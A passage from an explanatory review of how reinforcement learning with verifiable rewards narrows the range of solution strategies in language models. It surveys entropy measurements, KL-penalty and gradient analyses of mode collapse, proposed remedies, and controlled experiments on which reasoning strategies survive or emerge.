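Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each response as a proxy for the opening. They sampled 64 responses per problem on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and computed the entropy of the first calculations. The RLVR-trained Qwen models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which skipped SFT.

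| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) | First-calculation entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RLVR | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 37.7 | 77.4 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after RLVR | 54.6 | 77.4 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | 44.7 | 78.1 | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 |

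First-calculation entropy fell by 30% in the smaller Qwen model and 41% in the larger one, while pass@64 hardly changed. Fewer mistakes can't fully explain the drop, because entropy also fell among correct responses to GSM8K, from 0.89 to 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.30 in the other.

The 7-billion-parameter model could also still use many of the openings it had dropped. Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that were common in the base model's responses but absent from 64 of the trained model's responses. It then solved the problem 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. However, these longer problems leave much more to do after the opening. In a further Countdown experiment, the trained model's advantage in completion shrank as the remaining work grew.

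Olmo 3 became more accurate at each training stage while its first-calculation entropy stayed roughly level. Zhou and Li conclude that a staged process of SFT, preference training and RLVR can avoid the narrowing seen in the Qwen models. But Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 also differ in their pretraining, data and RLVR recipes, so the comparison can't show that the staged process prevented the narrowing.

The comparison also leaves out the Olmo 3 base model, and much of the variety may have been lost before the stage shown in the table's first Olmo row. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the embedding diversity of GSM8K responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.061 after SFT for the Think version and 0.105 for the Instruct version. Zhou and Li don't specify which version they tested, but both had already lost much of their diversity by this measure. Their result is therefore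 better evidence that RLVR preserved the remaining variety than that post-training as a whole did. Similarly, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested that was already trained on a stronger model's traces, RLVR raised accuracy and left first-calculation entropy almost unchanged on GSM8K and MATH-500.

The first calculation in a response is an imperfect guide to its solution path, as one of Zhou and Li's examples shows. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. One path is to work backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, so last year's total was 50. Another is to solve the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The Qwen2.5-7B base model worked backwards in 10 of 64 responses, and the RLVR model in none. Olmo 3 did so in 1 response after SFT, 8 after preference training and 6 after RLVR.

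However, the Olmo 3 response that Zhou and Li print as an example of working backwards begins by defining x and writing the total as 2x + 15. It then adds 5 to 110 and solves 2x + 15 = 115. Its first numerical calculation matches the backward path, but most of the solution is algebra. Some of the variety in the Olmo 3 results may therefore come from the order of steps rather than the method.

### Other tasks and larger models

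Countdown is only one puzzle, and both runs used models with 3 billion parameters. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to five tasks in which a program can tell one correct solution from another. The tasks are Countdown, colouring a graph, writing a short Python function, solving an equation with operations chosen from a menu, and choosing ingredients for a meal.

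The main score is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. Unlike coverage, it doesn't fall just because a model solves fewer problems. The score is 0.5 if a model divides its correct responses equally between two solutions, and 0.18 if it divides them 90% to 10%. The effective number of solutions, 1/(1 − score), is 2 in the first case and 1.22 in the second.

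d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three RLVR algorithms, and the score fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python task, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training. After training with one of the algorithms, that number was as low as 22.

They also tested seven commercial and large open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models solved most of the problems, but their effective number of solutions averaged only 1.17 to 1.47. More attempts helped little on some tasks. On the hardest Python problems in this test, which had an average of about 355 valid solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.34 in 512 attempts.

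Little other evidence is available on models of this size, but these results don't show that RLVR narrowed them. There are no earlier versions for comparison, and a model whose solutions to these tasks had never varied would get the same scores. The prompts asked for exactly one answer, so giving the same correct answer every time was reasonable. Prompt wording also had some effect. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the guidance from 16 equation-solving prompts at each of two difficulty levels, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost one more distinct solution per eight correct responses.

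## Why rewarding correct answers concentrates probability

Zhou and Li's feedback loop, which makes rare openings rarer, is an informal explanation for narrowing. Several researchers have tried to derive effects like this mathematically. Some calculate the probabilities a model would have if training maximised its objective perfectly, while others follow the probabilities as training changes them. The two approaches give different results for ways of solving a problem that work equally well. Both describe something much simpler than a language model, and the accompanying experiments use small models, so they are better evidence of what could cause narrowing than of how much each cause contributes.

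### The optimum under a KL penalty

Chen, Li and Zou treat reasoning as two steps. The model picks a pattern for the question, then carries it out and gets the answer right or wrong. They assume that each pattern r has a fixed success rate s(r), so training can only change π(r), the probability of picking it. With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

Σ π(r) s(r) − β Σ π(r) log[π(r) / π_ref(r)]

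where π_ref(r) is the pattern's share in the reference model. The first sum is the model's accuracy and the second is its KL divergence from the reference. To find the maximum, define

π\*(r) = π_ref(r) exp(s(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(r) = β log[π\*(r)/π_ref(r)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(r) log[π(r) / π\*(r)]

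The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

Suppose a model has three patterns, A, B and C, for a question.

| Pattern | Success rate | Reference share | Share × exp(s/β) at β = 0.1 | Optimal share at β = 0.1 | Optimal share at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 29.7 | 5% | 0% |
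| B | 60% | 70% | 282.4 | 46% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 298.1 | 49% | 100% |

The model's accuracy rises from 60% to 69% at β = 0.1 and to 80% at β = 0.001, the weight DeepSeek used for R1. With the smaller penalty, C is about 10⁸⁶ times as probable as B. A KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to argue that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But in practice, the model will never sample an option with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁶.

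If all three patterns had the same success rate, the exponential factors would cancel and the shares would stay at 20%, 70% and 10% for any β.

The formula applies to each question separately. If C works best on geometry questions and A on counting questions, the optimum uses C for geometry and A for counting, even when the penalty is tiny. The formula alone therefore does not explain a single default pattern across all questions, like the one Wang and colleagues found in several models. One pattern might be the best on nearly every question. Or the model might be unable to distinguish the questions suited to each pattern, in which case the optimum favours the pattern with the highest average success rate.

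### When a model can get better at a pattern

The result depends heavily on the assumption that success rates are fixed. Chen, Li and Zou base this assumption on their own experiments, and suggest that a model learns which pattern to choose much more easily than how to carry it out. The evidence for fixed rates is mixed. They found stable success rates on Countdown and on two of the extra mathematics problems, but not everywhere. Zhou and Li attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in their PPO run to better completion.

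Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the opposite case, in which training can adjust the probability of every complete response. Each response earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, this objective has infinitely many optima, because any mixture of correct responses gets a perfect score, whether it contains one response or thousands. With a penalty, there is a single optimum. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the closest to the base model of all models that are always right. Sampling from the filtered model is equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong response.

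In the filtered model, a pattern's share is proportional to its reference share times its original success rate. For A, B and C these products are 0.10, 0.42 and 0.08, so the shares become 17%, 70% and 13%. With fixed success rates, the same small penalty moved all the probability to C. Here it barely changes the shares, because once every pattern always succeeds, switching patterns doesn't increase the reward.

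Real models fall somewhere in between, but partly improving the weaker patterns is not enough to preserve them. Suppose training could raise the success rates of A, B and C to 90%, 95% and 99% but no higher. At β = 0.001, the gap of 4 percentage points between B and C would still make C more than 10¹⁶ times as probable as B. A gap of one point multiplies the odds in favor of the better pattern by about 22,000, and a gap of a tenth of a point multiplies them by 2.7. So a penalty this small preserves several patterns only if the model can learn to succeed almost equally often with each.

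### Equally good answers at the optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, compare any two responses at the optimum:

log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

R is the reward. At β = 0.001, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as an alternative that was equally common in the reference model. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

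When the rarer of two options has the higher reward, β determines which one is more probable at the optimum. By the formula, they are equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability. For patterns B and C, using their success rates as rewards, that is 0.2/ln 7, or about 0.103. Above this value, B, the more common pattern, is more probable at the optimum, and below it C, the more successful one, is.

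This formula is for the usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead. A common view is that reverse KL concentrates a model on one option while forward KL makes it cover them all, so switching to forward KL might seem to be a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the view doesn't carry over to penalties on a reward. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

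π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. Either penalty can preserve several good options or concentrate on one, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model.

If the reference model solves the pens and notebooks problem by algebra in 90% of its correct responses and by swaps in 10%, the optimum under a right-or-wrong reward has the same 90–10 split. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target like this as collapsed because they require every good response to have a high probability, but the model has not narrowed, since its split was just as uneven before training. For right-or-wrong rewards, "designed to mode collapse" is therefore too strong if it means that the objective destroys variety.

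Their own experiment, however, shows a loss of diversity that the optimum cannot explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one answer. In most of these it gave 1, which the base model preferred, and in the rest it gave 2. At the optimum, the model would still give both answers in the base model's ratio, so it would never come to prefer 2. At least part of the collapse must therefore come from the way training proceeds.

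### How gradient steps favour the leader

Suppose the model has one adjustable number, a logit z, for each possible response to a question. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The average reward is r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ, and its slope with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Plain policy gradient, without a penalty, moves each logit in proportion to this slope. Since log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂, the log-ratio of two correct responses, each with a reward of 1, changes at the rate

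(p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄)

Training raises the logits of both correct responses, but it raises the more probable response's logit faster. The gap between them widens until r̄ reaches 1, when the model no longer makes errors on that question. The two stay level only if their probabilities are exactly equal.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are spread. The table shows how the probabilities of two correct responses, initially 30% and 20%, change as the error rate falls from 50% to 1%.

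| Stage | Response 1 | Response 2 | All wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| End, if there is one wrong response | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| End, if there are 50 equally likely wrong responses | 98% | 1% | 1% |

If there is only one wrong response, training can remove most of the errors by lowering its logit. If there are 50, each has so little probability that its logit hardly moves, and nearly all of the improvement comes from raising the logit of the leading correct response. Real models have a vast number of possible wrong responses, which would make the narrowing worse. But their responses also share parameters, so reinforcing one solution by algebra probably raises the probability of many others, and we can't use the table to estimate how fast a real model would narrow.

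Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this equation for outcomes with any rewards. They conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, regardless of exploration, regularisation or the optimisation algorithm, but the equation doesn't support so broad a claim. The factor pᵢ comes from following the plain gradient of a softmax. The natural policy gradient, another standard method, instead moves each logit at the rate rᵢ − r̄, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct responses stays the same as the model becomes more accurate.

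A KL penalty also changes the result, because it pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. At β = 0.001, though, the pull is too weak to overcome the drift until the error rate on the question falls to roughly 0.1%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes less difference. For a single question, it scales the rate of change of every logit by the same factor, so, apart from sampling noise, the model passes through the same probabilities, only faster or slower.

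Sampling noise matters because real training uses only a few rollouts per question. A correct method that the model uses 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight. Those groups can't reinforce it, but they do reinforce other correct methods when they contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. The rare method gets a large boost when it does appear and succeeds, so the updates still follow the equation on average. But chance can start a drift toward one method, which later updates then amplify. Even if a model uses two methods equally often, only 27% of groups of eight contain four of each. This could explain why different runs on the 1-or-2 task settled on different answers.

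Drift also continues on questions the model can already solve, because 1 − r̄ is still 0.1 at 90% accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the loss in coverage to this overtraining.

Dymetman's small experiment distinguishes the optimum from the path training takes towards it, although Dymetman draws a different lesson. The task is to produce a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, whose first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model bases each symbol only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered model, which would use all nine. The trained model assigned 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% to 000 alone at β = 0.1.

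Dymetman attributes the collapse to the restriction on the model, but the restriction explains only part of it. When the restricted model cannot match the filtered model, a small β favours whichever attainable model is right most often, however narrow it is. Chen, Li and Zou's fixed success rates are a restriction of this kind. The restricted model can still always be right while using three sequences, for example by copying the first symbol twice. The objective scores such a model above one that produces only 000, because it can stay closer to the base model. The restriction therefore explains the loss of six correct sequences, but the fall from three to one must come from the path that training took. Dymetman reports that a model without the restriction also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model, and that the collapse was much milder when training started from a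 solution found with a larger β.

The four analyses reach different conclusions about equally good options largely because they assume different things.

| Analysis | What it follows | What happens to two equally good options |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Li and Zou | The optimum with a KL penalty, and exact gradient steps without one; success rates stay fixed | They keep their ratio at the optimum |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | The optimum with a forward or reverse KL penalty | They keep their ratio |
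| Sinha and colleagues | Exact gradient steps with no penalty | The more common one pulls ahead |
| Dymetman | The optimum with a KL penalty, then gradient steps on a tiny model | They keep their ratio at the optimum, but training may not reach it |

They agree that the reward alone provides no incentive to keep more than one correct response, and that a small KL penalty does little to preserve an option that succeeds less often than the best one.

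### Fast and slow selection of the best pattern

Chen, Li and Zou apply the same gradient equation to patterns with fixed but unequal success rates and no penalty. A pattern's logit then changes at the rate π(r)[s(r) − accuracy], so it rises if the pattern succeeds more often than the model does overall.

If the model's accuracy is higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best one, only the best pattern's logit rises. Chen, Li and Zou prove that the best pattern's share then approaches 100%, and that the time it takes to come within ε of 100% grows no faster than 1/ε.

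Progress can be slower when the second-best pattern also beats the model's overall accuracy. Let A, B and C have the same success rates as before but start with shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. The model's accuracy is 58.5%, just below B's success rate of 60%. C's advantage over the average is 21.5 points and B's is only 1.5, but B is 14 times as common, so their logits rise at almost the same rate (0.0108 for C and 0.0105 for B). In a numerical solution, B's share first grows from 70% to about 80%, at A's expense, before C overtakes it.

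Chen, Li and Zou give a time by which the model must have left this slow stage:

T₀ = [(C₁γ)^(2C₂γ) − 1] / [2 − 2π_ref(B)]

γ is the combined starting share of every pattern except B, divided by C's starting share, which is 0.30/0.05 = 6 in the example. C₁ = 3 is B's success rate divided by the gap between C's and B's success rates, and C₂ = 5 is 1 divided by that gap. T₀ is then about 3 × 10⁷⁵. In the numerical solution, the model's accuracy passes B's success rate at about time 30, and C becomes the most common pattern by about time 100.

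T₀ is an upper bound, so a huge value doesn't show that the delay is long. Some of Chen, Li and Zou's runs on long arithmetic started slowly, which is better evidence for a delay.

They also prove that, in this simplified setting, SFT moves a model's pattern shares towards those in the SFT data, so it might shorten the slow stage. In the example, if SFT raised C's share to 20% and cut A's to 10%, the model's accuracy would rise to 63%, above B's success rate, and RL would start in the fast stage.

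In both cases, the theory predicts that the best pattern eventually dominates. But real training uses small samples and stops after a limited number of steps, and in some controlled experiments it has settled on a worse pattern.

### Changing the reward or the target

If the objective doesn't reward variety, one response is to change the objective. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered model as the explicit training target, with a family of divergences that ranges between forward and reverse KL. According to Dymetman, who also worked on the paper, versions closer to forward KL preserved more variety, and there was a trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

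GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it picks the good response that the reference model considers most probable and uses it as an anchor, z. Every good response y then earns

R(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The added term cancels the reference model's preference, so at the optimum every good response has the same probability. The adjustment can be very small, such as about 0.002 for a response one-ninth as probable as the anchor when β = 0.001. On the 1-or-2 task, many of the MARA runs gave both answers about equally often and were as accurate as the ordinary runs.

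The results on other tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to each prompt. The base model averaged 4.01 and the GRPO-trained model 3.96. MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so even the forward version's gain could be chance. Both versions of MARA had lower embedding diversity than the base model. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

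None of these tests involved long reasoning traces, and such traces could cause a problem. A longer trace is usually much less probable than a short one because it contains more tokens. If each token lowers the log-probability by 0.4 on average, a correct trace that is 3,000 tokens longer than the anchor would receive an extra reward of 1.2 at β = 0.001. That is more than the reward for getting the answer right, so the method might encourage longer traces instead of new ways of solving problems.

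Sinha and colleagues remove the factor p from the gradient by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. Suppose five of eight rollouts solve the pens and notebooks problem by algebra, one solves it by swaps and two fail. If algebra and swaps count as separate outcomes, the reward for a correct solution becomes 8/5 = 1.6 for algebra and 8 for swaps, before a cap is applied to keep the updates stable. The outcomes' probabilities then settle in proportion to their original rewards, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely.

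They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a finite, known set of valid answers, and measured the percentage of those answers that the trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause and effect | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Finding logical rules for genetic interactions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but the comparison includes no results from before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. The 43.9% is also the best result from the 15 combinations of group size and cap that Sinha and colleagues tried on that task. With groups of four, which give only a rough estimate of how common each outcome is, their method found 17.6%, barely more than GRPO.

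On an ordinary mathematics problem, this approach also needs a definition of what counts as a different outcome. All correct responses end in the same answer, so if the answer is the outcome, the scaling can't favour swaps over algebra. Someone would have to label the methods first. MARA needs no labels, but it treats every wording as a separate response, so a method the model can phrase in many ways would get a larger share of the probability than one it can phrase in only a few.

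## Controlled experiments on which strategies survive and whether new ones appear

The simplest theory of pattern selection predicts that the most successful pattern eventually takes over. This prediction is hard to test on public models because developers rarely disclose their pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell which strategies a model had learned before RLVR. Several research groups have therefore controlled what a model learns before RLVR, either by pretraining small models from scratch or by teaching a model particular strategies just before RLVR. Their tasks are simple and some of their models have well under a billion parameters, but the researchers know much more about which strategies each model started with.

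### Which format wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are code, each set with a distinct layout, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose, so a program could identify which set each response resembled. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K problems, mostly with PPO.

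A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within its first pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

The winning format wasn't always the most common one at the start. In another run, the model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its responses and TinyGSM in 28%, yet it too switched to TinyGSM within one pass. TinyGSM was also the more accurate format in most of the small models, which fits the theory. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell, even though it started with a similar mix of formats and TinyGSM was still more accurate. Exact gradient steps would not replace a more accurate format with a less accurate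 one, so the cause must be something outside the theory, such as sampling noise, PPO's approximations or differences between the training and test questions.

After pretraining on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model instead settled on prose, which had been its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose. If so, a format's accuracy before RLVR matters less than how much the model can improve at it, which a theory with fixed success rates can't account for.

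Two changes to the training method reduced the concentration. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose responses and kept pass@64 stable, and accuracy on a single attempt was similar. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct responses, caused only a mild shift towards one format but was less accurate than PPO.

These are formats rather than solution paths. A program and a paragraph can solve the pens and notebooks problem with the same equation, so a model could switch format without changing its method. RLVR also changed more than the format. After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems rose from 33.4% to 43.8%.

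### Habits a model needs beforehand

RLVR can reinforce a strategy only if the model sometimes succeeds while using it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same PPO recipe. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify four habits: verifying results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

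To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before RLVR on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits. After this priming, the same RLVR brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Priming worked just as well when every example displayed the habits but reached a wrong answer. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Neither correct examples nor longer responses can therefore explain the gain.

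Not all the habits survived RLVR. When Llama had learned all four, backtracking and verification became more frequent, while subgoals and working backwards became rarer. But subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the priming examples had combined them only with backtracking. Whether a habit survives seems to depend partly on which other habits the model has learned.

Every priming set with real reasoning included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether another habit could take its place. The labels could also understate verification if the labeller relies on remarks such as "too high". Late in training, Qwen stopped writing these remarks and tried one combination after another until it hit the target, but it was still checking its results.

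*SkillFactory* addresses habits that the base model lacks by fine-tuning the model on rearranged samples of its own responses before RLVR. The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model to write examples.

### When a quick answer earns as much

Extended reasoning may bring little extra reward on some tasks. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on yes-or-no judgements from Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaks the sensitivity guidelines. Human labels supplied the correct answers. The table gives macro-F1, a measure of accuracy calculated separately for "yes" and "no" and then averaged, with a maximum of 1.

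| Model and task | Before, no reasoning | Before, with reasoning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, query sensitivity | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5, response sensitivity | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 |
| Qwen2.5, quality of response text | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5, quality of suggested title | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 |
| Mistral, query sensitivity | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| Mistral, response sensitivity | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
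| Mistral, quality of response text | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Mistral, quality of suggested title | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 |

Responses shortened sharply after about 70 training steps. On query sensitivity, Qwen's responses fell from about 300 tokens to about 170. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and describe the reasoning as shrinking towards zero, although by their figures it roughly halved. They attribute this to a quick guess earning as much reward as a long deliberation. The responses shifted towards direct solution and away from the reflection that Wang and colleagues found to be the default in models trained for mathematics.

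Qwen's final score on query sensitivity was almost exactly its original score without reasoning, as we would expect if it had stopped using its reasoning. On two other tasks it ended below both of its earlier scores, so something else must have gone wrong. One possible cause is that training rewarded the number of correct answers, while macro-F1 gives the rarer answer equal weight. If 90% of queries are harmless, a model that calls every query harmless earns 90% of the reward but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. Mistral improved on all four tasks, so RLVR on subjective judgements isn't harmful in general.

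Longer responses alone did not restore Qwen's query sensitivity score. When Dong and colleagues added a length target for both right and wrong answers, Qwen wrote about 990 tokens of mostly useless text and scored 0.760. When they gave a length bonus only for correct answers, its responses were about as long, but it scored 0.851.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

In *Echo Chamber*, one format displaced the others across the whole problem set. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed a task on which a model does best by keeping two strategies and choosing between them.

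The task uses the whole numbers from 0 to 10. After each operation, the model divides by 11 and keeps the remainder, so 9 + 4 = 2. In this system, called a finite field, every multiplication except by zero can be undone. For example, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. Each problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't simply rely on arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

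In an evaluation problem, the model is given the starting number and must find the result. For example, it might start with 1, add 3 and multiply by 4, working modulo 11. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order: 1 + 3 = 4, and 4 × 4 = 16, which reduces to 5. In an inversion problem, the model is given the result and must find the starting number. If adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 5, backward reasoning undoes the steps: 5 × 3 = 15, which reduces to 4, and 4 − 3 = 1. Either strategy can solve either kind of problem, but the unsuitable one is harder to carry out. Forward reasoning on the inversion problem, for instance, requires building and solving the equation 4x + 1 = 5.

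Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two, on problems with two to five steps. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on these longer problems.

| Strategies taught | Stage | Evaluation | Inversion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | After SFT | 97.1 | 10.7 | 57.0 |
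| Forward | After GRPO | 99.3 | 11.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward | After SFT | 11.9 | 38.9 | 24.5 |
| Backward | After GRPO | 11.6 | 96.0 | 50.8 |
| Both | After SFT | 64.3 | 27.1 | 47.0 |
| Both | After GRPO | 97.1 | 94.1 | 95.7 |

The models with one strategy learned to use it very well on the problems that suit it, but made no progress on the others. After SFT, the model with both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 GRPO steps, it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Its accuracy kept rising long after that, as it got better at carrying out the reasoning steps. This second improvement needed hard training problems. When the researchers instead ran GRPO on problems with two to five steps, accuracy on long inversion problems reached only 32.2%.

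GRPO narrowed the model's choice of strategy on individual problems, but not across the whole set. Before GRPO, the model used both strategies about equally on each kind of problem, so its choice had 1 bit of entropy within each kind. Afterwards, the kind of problem almost entirely determined the strategy, and that entropy fell close to zero. Over an equal mix of the two kinds, the model still used each strategy half the time, so the total entropy was still 1 bit. Eight attempts at one problem would look like mode collapse, although the model had lost neither strategy. This matches the theoretical optimum for a model that can tell which strategy suits each question.

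An uneven mix of problems can also make one strategy look dominant. When 90% of the training problems were evaluations, about 90% of the responses used forward reasoning. The model's accuracy remained nearly perfect because it still used backward reasoning where it was needed, so the high share of forward reasoning doesn't show that GRPO had almost eliminated the alternative. Wang and colleagues' finding that Nemotron 1.5B mostly reflected and verified on AIME 2024 could likewise be due to the problems tested rather than a loss of other patterns. A better test would check whether the mix of patterns changes on problems that suit a different pattern.

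Choosing the right strategy was unusually easy in this experiment, because the wording of a question shows which kind it is and the wrong strategy almost always fails on long problems. Even so, the result depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, models that knew both strategies ended with average rewards of 51% to 54% in three of four settings and 96% in the fourth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't break these runs down by strategy, but the low scores resemble those of models that knew only one strategy.

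### Building shorter procedures

GRPO chose and improved strategies in that experiment but did not create any. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for procedures that were absent from the model's pretraining. They pretrained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using a known set of rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining included only single replacements like these.

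In RLVR, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. At the first of five difficulty levels, it could do this with single replacements. At the second level, that method needed one replacement more than the token limit allowed, and each later level added one more, so the model had to find a shorter route. Training covered only the first three levels.

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the base model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level. It solved ten problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After GRPO training, the model solved problems at both of those levels within 16 attempts.

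The model did so by merging steps. Some merged steps combined a sequence of replacements, such as reducing "bae" straight to "a", and others made independent replacements at the same time. Because the rules are known, a program could check whether each merged step was valid. Valid merged sequences began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, the model was mostly reusing merged steps it had found earlier.

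The base model's scores of zero partly reflect the token limit, since pretraining had covered every rule the problems required. RLVR taught the model to combine those rules in a shorter form. The reward checked only the format and the final letter. With 20 letters in the alphabet, a model that guessed the final letter at random in the right format would have a 5% chance of being correct on each attempt and a 56% chance of being correct at least once in 16 attempts. The check on individual steps is therefore better evidence of a new procedure than the number of problems solved.

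That check also separates GRPO from rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's successful rollouts and trains it to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by considering one feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut. If n of the G rollouts for a problem succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO pushes its probability in the direction of

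k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, half of which contain the shortcut. This calculation ignores clipping and the KL penalty, but it shows why failed attempts can be useful.

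The new procedures still depended on pretraining. Merged steps appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained long runs of reductions. In one comparison, two models saw reductions about equally often, but the one whose reductions were more scattered developed far fewer merged steps.

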